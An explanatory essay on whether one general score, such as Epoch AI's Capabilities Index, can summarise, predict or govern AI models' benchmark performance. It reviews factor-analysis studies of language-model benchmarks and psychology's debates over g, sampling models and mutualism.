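# Whether a single number can forecast what an AI model will do

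## What it would mean for one number to govern model performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Designers build benchmarks to measure different abilities, such as solving competition mathematics problems, repairing faults in real software, or answering questions about images. But a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and vision too, and several groups now combine a model's results into one general score meant to represent its overall capability. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI of 174, five points above the previous high.

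The method behind the index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and fitted them with one number per model and two per benchmark, some 250 numbers in all. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values accounted on average for 81 per cent of the variation between models; on those with more than 25, they accounted for 71 per cent. The paper describes its own assumption, that a single number captures a model's capabilities, as "of course not the case", yet the number works fairly well. How far it can be trusted to forecast what a model will do next depends on why it works.

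### A table that one number fills

Researchers keep benchmark results in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Equal gains in percentage points can represent very different improvements. Going from 98 to 99 per cent halves a model's errors, while going from 50 to 51 reduces them by only 2 per cent. Researchers therefore usually convert each score to a logit, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A score of 50 per cent has a logit of 0, 73 per cent about 1, 88 per cent about 2 and 95 per cent about 3. Scores below 50 per cent have negative logits.

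Take four invented models with general scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and three invented benchmarks with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Multiply each general score by each weight:

| Model (general score) | Mathematics (weight 0.5) | Coding (weight 1) | Vision (weight 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (−1) | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| B (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D (2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The products match every score in the table exactly, so the table has rank one. The rank of a score matrix is how many numbers per model are needed to rebuild it to a given accuracy.

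The real index has nearly the same form. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the logit of a model's expected score equals the benchmark's slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Multiplied out, this is the weight times the general score, minus a constant for the benchmark's difficulty, which is zero in the invented table. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual grid puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Because their slopes differ, a model that climbs from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

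Variance is the average squared distance of a column's scores from their mean. Vision has nine times the variance of mathematics here because its weight is three times as large. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. Every pair in the table has a correlation of exactly 1, since each column is a multiple of the same four numbers. Correlations between real benchmarks are lower, and Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 between models' rankings across 17 of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance across models. This sum, called the first component, captures all the variance in the invented table.

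Suppose model C scores 0.5 on vision instead of 1.5, which means 62 per cent instead of 82. Its general score of 1 still predicts 1.5, so the cell has a residual, the actual score minus the predicted one, of −1. The matrix now strictly has rank two, but the correlation between mathematics and vision falls only to 0.97, and the first component still captures 98 per cent of the variance. That share barely changes even though the forecast for model C is wrong by twenty percentage points on an entire benchmark, an error that someone using the model to read scanned invoices would notice.

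Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, than its general score predicted. They also found that several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

Factor analysis, often confused with PCA, treats the spoiled cell differently. A PCA component is a weighted sum of the scores, computed with no assumption about where they came from. A factor is an unobserved variable that the analyst assumes underlies the scores and explains why they correlate. Each benchmark's score is then modeled as the factor times a weight, called a loading, plus a part specific to that benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fits models of this kind to more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of language models, with a separate residual variance for each test question.

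On the spoiled table, a one-factor model accounts for all the variance in mathematics and coding and 93 per cent of the variance in vision. It treats the other 7 per cent as specific to vision, the column that was altered. PCA has no separate term for variance specific to one benchmark. Its first component leaves about 3 per cent of the variance in mathematics and coding unexplained and only 1 per cent in vision, so most of the misfit falls in the unaltered columns.

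The two techniques also differ in the direction of causation, since a component is calculated from the scores while a factor is assumed to produce them. Factor analysis makes this assumption before anyone looks at the data, so a well-fitting model does not establish that the factor is a cause.

### Summarising, predicting, governing

People make three claims about a general score, each stronger than the last, and evidence for one does not support the next.

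The most modest claim is that the number summarises existing scores. Small residuals on the scores used in the fit are enough to support it. The 81 per cent that Ho and colleagues report is evidence of this kind, because they compared their fitted values with those same scores. Such a summary is useful because it can replace a very large table, and Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts any ECI value back into an expected score on each benchmark. But the summary is only as broad as the benchmarks in it, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own domain.

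A stronger claim is that the number predicts scores that were not used in the fit, such as those missing from the empty four-fifths of the table, those of next year's model, or those on a benchmark that nobody has written yet. To test this, an analyst has to hide some scores, fit the rest, and compare the forecasts with the hidden scores. The choice of which scores to hide matters, because filling a gap between two similar models on a familiar benchmark is much easier than forecasting how a new kind of model will do on a new kind of task. The forecasts work as long as whatever pattern produced the old scores also produces the new ones, so their success doesn't show what causes the scores.

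The strongest claim is that the number governs performance. A governing variable causes performance on many tasks, so changing it by any route changes them all in the predicted way. Suppose a developer raises model B's general score in the invented table from 0 to 1. If that score governs performance, mathematics must rise by 0.5, coding by 1 and vision by 1.5, whether the developer used more data, longer training or a better algorithm. Only experiments that change a model's training and then measure its performance on all the tasks can test this.

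*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the parallel dispute over human intelligence with two examples. Several mediocre thermometers in various places will give correlated readings because temperature drives them all. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but it is calculated from companies' fortunes and does not cause them. The correlations could look much the same in both cases, but an experiment could distinguish them, for example by raising the temperature and checking whether the thermometer readings rise together.

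Holding a thumb on one of the thermometers raises only that thermometer's reading, and this doesn't make temperature any less real. Similarly, if training on geometry problems improved only a model's mathematics, that result alone would not refute a governing variable. It would show that the calculated score can rise without the supposed cause rising. Much stronger evidence against a governing variable would be that gains are nearly always narrow, or that models trained in different ways reach the same general score with quite different strengths and weaknesses.

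Psychologists worked through this logic in the 1940s while arguing over what terms like "drive" and "habit strength" stood for. In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) separated two kinds of concept. An intervening variable is a quantity that scientists calculate from observations without claiming anything beyond them. Their example is a wire's electrical resistance, which is the number of volts needed to produce each ampere of current. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is something that scientists suppose exists but have not observed.

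The practical difference between an intervening variable and a hypothetical construct is how each can be wrong. If the observed regularities hold, a statement about an intervening variable is true, and the only remaining question is whether the variable is convenient. A hypothetical construct has what they call "surplus meaning", so it can be false even when every regularity it was meant to explain holds. In their example, one can derive the law that a gas's pressure times its volume stays constant from the theory that the gas consists of small moving particles, but one can't derive the theory from the law.

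By this test the ECI, as Epoch AI calculates it, is an intervening variable. A general score that predicts well is also one, just as electrical resistance is an intervening variable even though it applies to voltages that nobody has tried. The claim that the score governs performance goes beyond an intervening variable, because it asserts that something inside models, or in how training shapes them, produces the performance.

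None of this makes an intervening variable trivial. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that a physicist can measure electric current by the silver it deposits or by the needle it deflects, and that no definition guarantees the two will agree. Their agreement is an empirical fact. Mathematics and coding benchmarks also rank models in roughly the same order, which is likewise a discovery, and a fairly surprising one.

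MacCorquodale and Meehl warned that a concept can shift from summarizing observations to naming something behind them without anyone saying so. Their example is Freud's libido, which began as a general name for sexual needs and soon became something that could flow, be dammed up and turn into anxiety. "General capability" could shift in the same way. Citing a model's high ECI doesn't explain its success on a new exam if the ECI is only shorthand for its other exam results. Anyone who means more than that has to say what the extra thing is, and MacCorquodale and Meehl would add that it must be compatible with what the more basic science has established. For a language model, that science is presumably the study of training and of the network's internals.

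### Two worlds with the same score matrix

Greg Burnham, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), describes two worlds that could each explain why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that have little in common on the surface. Developers can only raise that ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the work that improves one does nothing for the others. Developers still work on all of them because customers want them all.

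The invented table is consistent with either explanation. In the deep world, the four models have increasing amounts of one ability, which helps most with vision and least with mathematics. But A, B, C and D could also be four yearly releases from one company, which each year buys enough mathematics problems to add half a logit, enough coding exercises to add one, and enough labelled images to add one and a half. The three purchases are unrelated, but they would produce exactly the same table. The "general score" would then only measure how many years, or yearly budgets, had gone into each model.

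Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with few scores spread over a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

A model's scores in three areas, including vision, could rise together because developers choose to improve all three or because all three depend on one underlying ability. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would have to stop working on image skills while continuing the rest. Under the first explanation, vision scores would then stall while the other two kept rising. Under the second, vision needs no separate work, so its scores would rise with the others. Companies whose customers want all three skills have little reason to try this, so the available data includes few models that could settle the question, and adding another hundred built on the same commercial plan would not help.

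AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained just to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

The pure form of the deep world, in which models differ in one ability and nothing else, is hard to defend. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering alone the order flips, with Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167, while Astra scores 170 on mathematics. If there were only one ability, only noise could produce that reversal. Hardy and colleagues found a strong and stable general factor in their leaderboard data but still rejected the model in which it is the only factor. Burnham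 took a smaller second component in Epoch AI's data as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. He also granted that some skill surely carries over between tasks, so the open question is how much.

The answer matters most for forecasts about tasks that no developer is working on. If the general score mostly tracks a shared ability, a model with a higher score should do better on those tasks too. If it mostly tracks how much developers have spent on everything customers ask for, it won't help predict performance on a task that nobody has asked for. A chart of the ECI would look the same in both cases, because even in a fully contingent world, scores can keep rising across the board as long as developers have the money and data to improve every ability at once.

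## Correlations among benchmark scores across many models

Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when one test involves words and another involves numbers. They call this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold. Until about 2023 there were too few capable language models to test for the same pattern in AI. Several groups have since done so, and all of them found a positive manifold or something very close to it. They have not agreed on how many underlying dimensions explain it.

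### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public set of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a rule that balances goodness of fit against simplicity, they identified three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance, respectively.

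The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling (predicting plain text). But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), a difference that a single general score would average out.

A sample of 29 models is small for 27 tasks, and 17 of the models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want 0.95. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and got roughly the same groups of tasks. Still, the models all date from 2020 to early 2023, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

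A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a sample twenty times larger in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies and withdrawn models, which left 591. The average correlation among their 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They kept one factor based on parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it captures more variance than its counterpart in random data of the same size.

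A statistical model with only that general factor fitted the scores poorly. The version that fitted also had a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and three links between pairs of similar tests. Its general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

The average correlation of 0.73 is partly due to the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve came from a single exam, MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects. In the published table, the European and American history tests correlate at 0.97, and the three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 or more. Removing both history tests, two of the knowledge tests and WinoGrande (which correlates at 0.95 with another test, HellaSwag) lowers the average correlation among the remaining seven to 0.63. Ilić and Gignac concede that a set this narrow, with no spatial tests, may have inflated the general factor.

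Oddly, the lowest correlation in their table, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from that same exam. Models averaged 33 and 31 per cent on them, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The correlation may be low because many models were close to guessing, which leaves little real difference between them to measure.

### Newer models, harder benchmarks

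Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks comes from a more varied set. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Pairs from the same category had a median correlation of 0.79, and pairs from different categories 0.68. (Further down, the same write-up has 15 benchmarks and swaps the two category figures, but only the first version fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.)

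The difference between correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 is smaller in practice than it looks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, whichever of two randomly chosen models is ahead on one benchmark will also be ahead on another of the same kind about 80 per cent of the time, and on one of a different kind about 75 per cent of the time. A buyer who chose between two coding models by their mathematics scores would therefore pick the worse coder about one time in four, compared with about one in five using another coding benchmark.

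Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model itself under the same conditions. Each of the 421 usable rows was a model at one thinking-effort setting, and 96 rows had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Across those 96, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, every pair correlated positively, and the first component captured 79.4 per cent of the variance. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, as it did in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where that factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

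The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), where the first component of five benchmarks captured 90 per cent of the variance. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and interprets this as a sign that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But the paper includes pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. If this pair had only five, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.04 would run from about −0.87 to 0.89, which is too wide to show whether the two skills are related.

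### Eight skills in place of one

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 public tasks, using three prompts for each task. They reached a very different count, finding eight factors, which they call skills. These include everyday language understanding, reading long documents, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning. The factors didn't always follow subject matter. SQuALity, a test of faithful summaries, fell under the same factor as a mathematics test, which the researchers attribute to both tests demanding exactness.

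The count of eight skills came from two rules. Each factor had to capture more variance than an average benchmark does, and the factors together had to capture at least 85 per cent of the variance. The 85 per cent target was a choice, and a lower one could have given fewer skills. Zhu notes that when benchmarks correlate highly, parallel analysis is stricter than the first rule.

Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the skills are uncorrelated with one another. If models do share a general ability, this assumption splits it among the skills, which is why Zhu avoided it. Finding eight skills therefore doesn't rule out a dominant dimension, because the method would have hidden one. Maimon and colleagues describe the number eight as a compromise between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation.

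Their eight skills are at least stable. When they removed 30 per cent of the models at random, all eight reappeared with little change, but extracting only six or seven factors merged some skills and lost others. Across the 13 models that also appeared in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the task scores did better, at about 0.86, though they point out that a small group of tasks was responsible for most of that agreement. The skill scores therefore don't help someone who only wants to know which model people will prefer. They are more useful for choosing between two models with the same rating, since those can have quite different profiles.

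### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

All these analyses need models that have taken the same tests, and most models have not. The ECI gets round this by estimating how hard each benchmark is along with how capable each model is. Epoch AI gives the formula as

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the function that turns a logit back into a percentage. With a slope of 1, gaps of 0, 1 and 2 between capability and difficulty give expected scores of 50, 73 and 88 per cent. Each further unit buys less, because there are fewer wrong answers left to fix. The slope depends on how varied the problems are. A benchmark that mixes easy and very hard problems has a shallow slope, since models keep picking up points over a wide range of capability.

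Suppose an early model takes only an old exam and scores 50 per cent, while a late model takes only a new exam and scores 73 per cent. Their scores can't yet be compared. A middle model takes both exams and scores 88 per cent on the old one and 50 per cent on the new one. If the old exam's difficulty is set at 0 and both slopes at 1, the early model has a capability of 0 and the middle model has a capability of 2. Because the middle model scored 50 per cent on the new exam, that exam's difficulty is also 2, which puts the late model's capability at 3. The formula then predicts that the late model would score 95 per cent on the old exam, which it never took.

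The link can also carry errors. If the middle model's developer had trained it on problems like those in the new exam and raised its score there to 73 per cent, the exam's estimated difficulty would be 1 instead of 2. The late model's estimated capability would then fall from 3 to 2, even though its own score had not changed. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so training one model this way has less effect, but the practice would still distort the scale if it were common across the industry.

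In an early version of Epoch AI's data, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 54 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and GPT-5 scored 91 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition-mathematics test. GPT-4 links the two models because it took both tests, scoring 92 per cent on GSM8K and 1 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index still includes GSM8K, HellaSwag and other benchmarks that current models have nearly maxed out because little else would connect those models to ones from 2023.

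Scores near 0 or 100 per cent, like GPT-4's 92 and 1, give imprecise estimates of capability, however, because the curve is almost flat at both ends. In the toy version of the index in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95 per cent puts it at 176, give or take 4. The steepness of the curve is proportional to p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.0475 at 95 per cent, so the same error in the score produces an error in capability about five times larger. No finite capability has an expected score of 100 per cent, so a perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower number. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of number affects the index.

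The formula does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty preserves the gaps between them, so the expected scores stay the same. Doubling them all while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two values by hand, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 174 is not 16 per cent more capable than one at 150.

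By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a value. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record. Bogaart and colleagues put GPT-6 Astra behind it at 169 in November 2026, and in October they put both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Lee's earlier figures for Astra and Fable 5.1 were two or three points lower. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results for one model can shift the values of others.

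In 2026, Epoch AI also changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new version as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Under the new version, the probability that Astra is more capable is 72 per cent against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99 per cent against Fable 5.1. Those probabilities are based on the assumption that capability is one number, even though Fable 5.1 led Astra on software engineering.

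Epoch AI found that the ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks. That is higher than the benchmarks' correlations with each other, but a high figure is expected because the index uses those same benchmarks as inputs. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so for at least one benchmark the ECI is a poor guide to how models rank, even though that benchmark is one of its inputs.

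### Why one study reports a third of the variance and another nine-tenths

| Study | Models and benchmarks | Largest dimension | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | All variance, divided among three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 65.6% | All variance, beside a narrower factor |
| Zhu, factor analysis | 96 rows, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | Only the variance that benchmarks share |
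| Zhu, PCA | 96 rows, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% | All variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 benchmarks | 90% | All variance |

Much of the disagreement comes from analysts counting different things. If k benchmarks have an average correlation of r, the first component must capture at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance, because a plain average of the standardised scores already captures that much. For Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.56, the minimum is 58 per cent. The data behind the "three factors" therefore also contain one large dimension, and the 33 per cent is one factor's share after the analysis divides that dimension up.

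For Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, the first component explains at least 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 65.6 per cent for their general factor. The first component's share is larger because it includes some variance that the general factor excludes, namely variance specific to a single test and variance that only the knowledge and reading tests share.

Zhu's 74.5 per cent comes from a three-factor model and counts only the variance that the benchmarks share. Parallel analysis had supported one factor. A one-factor model would have given 100 per cent whatever the data, because its single factor accounts for all the shared variance. A percentage of this kind therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many factors the model had.

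Raw percentages can also make one dimension look like several. In an invented example, five models with capabilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 take an easy exam with a difficulty of −2 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. Capability alone determines each model's scores, without noise. Yet the raw scores on the two exams correlate at only 0.74, because the strong models bunch near the top of the easy exam and the weak ones near the bottom of the hard exam. The scores correlate perfectly when converted to logits or ranks. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share likewise rises from 74.5 per cent with raw scores to 91.8 with logits and 94.5 with ranks.

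The correlation between benchmarks depends just as much on how widely the models' general scores vary. Suppose a model's logit on any benchmark is its general score plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If general scores have a variance of 4, any two benchmarks correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If we include only this year's models, and their general scores have half the standard deviation, and so a variance of 1, the correlation drops to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, with the same benchmarks and noise.

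Benchmarks differ a lot in the range of model release dates they cover. Epoch AI's results for METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Its results for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024.

To see how much of the pattern comes from newer models beating older ones, Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark and reran the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for that fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so it is unclear from the 96 rows how large the real fall was, or whether there was one. With one row per underlying model, the share fell by 24 points from 90.2 per cent. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in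 leaderboard data largely reflects model size. Zhu reports that the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

Because some benchmark scores are missing, analysts must either drop models or accept less reliable correlations. Zhu used only models with complete scores, which cut the sample from 421 to 96 and left only recent models that had been tested on all the professional-work benchmarks. Epoch AI kept more of its data by comparing benchmarks two at a time, but some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

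### Correlations describe a population

These figures describe differences across models, not any single model. If every model gained one logit on coding, each would be better at coding, but the correlations between logit scores would not change. A skill that all models have equally, or that none has, can't show up as a factor, however much it matters to users. The number of factors reflects how many ways the models differ, which need not match the number of abilities any one model has.

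Within a population of models, though, the correlations are strong enough to be useful. Someone with no coding results for two models can usually pick the one that is better at coding from their other scores. This supports using a general score to summarize models like those in the sample, provided the new benchmark is also like those in the sample.

Scores are harder to summarize with a single number when people are included alongside models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which attempts to put people and models on the same scale, uses four numbers because no single index could produce both orderings.

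## Other explanations for a dominant dimension

When benchmarks all correlate positively, a dominant first component follows from algebra, whatever caused the correlations. The cause could be one underlying ability, many small unrelated skills that different benchmarks happen to share, or separate skills that help each other grow. For language models, it could also be model size or release date, which researchers can often look up.

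### What the algebra guarantees

Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of r and each has a variance of 1. A weighted sum of their scores, with weights a and b, has a variance of a² + b² + 2abr. PCA picks the weights that maximize this variance while keeping a² + b² at 1. If r is positive, 2abr is positive only when a and b have the same sign, so the best weights have the same sign.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem extends this to any number of benchmarks. A matrix whose entries are all positive, such as a table of positive correlations, has a single largest eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector has only positive entries. Here the eigenvalue is the variance that the first component captures, and the eigenvector lists the component's weights. If all the correlations are known to be positive, finding that every benchmark contributes positively to the first component therefore adds no information.

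The previous section gave the smallest share of the variance that this component can capture when p benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ:

(1 + (p − 1)ρ)/p

If every pair correlates at exactly ρ, the share equals this minimum, because each row of the correlation table then adds up to 1 + (p − 1)ρ. That sum is the largest eigenvalue, and the total variance is p. Twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 give 6.5/12, or 54 per cent. Seventeen that correlate at 0.73, Epoch AI's median, give 12.68/17, or 75 per cent. As the number of benchmarks grows, the share falls towards ρ itself. So saying that one dimension captures 75 per cent of the variance is largely the same as saying that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.73.

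A single factor can account for much of the variance in test scores even when the correlations between the tests are random. Psychologists call the general factor in human test scores g. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi (2007) filled correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random numbers between 0 and 1. Over a thousand tables, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average. Shalizi puts the typical figure for real intelligence tests at around a third.

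The first of these random tables had a factor that accounted for 56 per cent of the variance. One test hardly correlated with it, and dropping that test raised the figure to 68 per cent. Shalizi argues that intelligence tests have been selected in a similar way, because new tests gain acceptance by correlating with the old ones. AI benchmarks probably face a milder form of this selection. If the newest models did no better on a benchmark than models from 2023, many people would assume the benchmark was flawed.

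### Many causes that look like one

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a pupil's grade in a subject such as English is the sum of a general factor, a factor specific to that subject, and noise. His proposal requires much more than a large first component. If only the general factor links the subjects, the correlation between any two must equal the product of their loadings on that factor.

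For example, if English, French, mathematics and music have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then English and French correlate at 0.72, mathematics and music correlate at 0.42, and the product is 0.30. Pairing English with mathematics (0.63) and French with music (0.48) gives the same product. Spearman's data came close to satisfying such equations. Larger and more varied data sets did not, and later psychologists added narrower factors alongside the general one. Shalizi thinks these additions made factor analysis better at describing correlations but nearly useless for explaining them.

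Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that scores can pass Spearman's test without a general cause. Suppose models differ on 1,000 independent elements, or small skills. Each benchmark draws on a random fraction q of them, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths on those elements. If q is 0.73, each benchmark uses 730 elements and shares about 0.73 × 730, or 533, with any other benchmark. If each element has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 730, of which about 533 comes from the shared elements. The correlation between two benchmarks is therefore about 533/730, or 0.73, which equals q.

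If two benchmarks draw different fractions, q₁ and q₂, they correlate at √q₁ × √q₂. The correlation is still a product of one number per benchmark, as Spearman's theory requires, so the two theories predict the same pattern.

Shalizi simulated a version of this with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. A single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and a standard statistical check did not indicate that a second factor was needed (p = 0.71). The average over a thousand repeats was lower, at 29 per cent.

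Benchmarks would have to share more than Shalizi's tests did to produce the correlations found in AI. At a correlation of 0.73, any two benchmarks would share over half of the whole pool. That is a lot, but perhaps not absurd, since most of the tasks require a model to follow written instructions, keep track of intermediate results and give its answer in the right form.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises several objections that psychologists have raised to Thomson's model. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks seem to need nearly the same elements. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the model predicts that it will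 impair many.

Shalizi thinks the sampling model's worst problem is that its simulated scores pass the check for a single factor, while scores from real intelligence tests fail it. AI scores fail it too, since both Hardy and colleagues and Ilić and Gignac found that one factor alone did not fit their data. If the sampling idea is right for language models, the elements that each benchmark draws on can't be entirely random. Coding benchmarks, for instance, would have to share more elements with one another than with tests of world knowledge.

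A general score could still forecast fairly well under Thomson's model, because a new benchmark that draws on the same pool of elements would correlate with the old ones. But the general score would not be a governing variable. If a developer improved 100 elements chosen at random, every benchmark would rise by a similar amount, but if those 100 were elements that only coding benchmarks use, only coding scores would rise.

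*Process-overlap theory* is a similar, more recent account. Kovacs and Conway (2019) use it to explain why people's scores on different tests correlate, without assuming a general intelligence. They conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities. IQ would then be like the economic index from the first section, which summarises companies' fortunes without causing them.

Correlations alone cannot distinguish a factor model from Thomson's, as Shalizi says again in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). As an idea for future work, he suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. In a model with fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a line, a plane or another flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors. Thomson's model seems to impose no such restriction if there are more abilities than tests.

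### Abilities that strengthen one another

Separate abilities can also become correlated because each helps the others develop. Van der Maas and colleagues compare this to a set of lakes. Lakes with cleaner water may also have more plants and more fish, because these support one another, so a factor analysis of the lakes could find a dominant factor even though no single property drives the rest. In one of their human examples, better short-term memory helps a child develop better thinking strategies, which in turn make the memory more efficient.

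Their model, called mutualism, borrows an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Without the sum, each ability would grow quickly, then level off at its own limit.

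With two abilities and both values of M set to 0.5, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.5x₁. Someone with a limit of 10 for each ability ends up at 20 on both. Someone whose limits are 13 and 10 ends up at 24 and 22. Raising one ability's limit by 3 points therefore adds 4 points to that ability and 2 points to the other.

Solving the equations gives x₁ = (4/3)K₁ + (2/3)K₂, and the same for x₂ with K₁ and K₂ swapped. If the two limits vary from person to person with equal variance and no correlation, the two final abilities correlate at 0.8. A factor analysis of many such abilities would find a strong general factor, though nothing in the model corresponds to it.

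Something similar could happen during a language model's training. A model that reads better can learn more from the mathematics in its training text, and one that reasons better can learn more from the code. If so, improving one skill would improve others, which people might take as evidence for a single underlying ability.

The two explanations still differ in how the gains spread. In the example above, raising the first limit produces gains in a ratio of 4 to 2, while raising the second produces gains in a ratio of 2 to 4. A governing variable would produce the same ratio however the developer improved the model. Mutualism also operates only during growth, so once training has finished, giving a model a better calculator should not improve its vocabulary.

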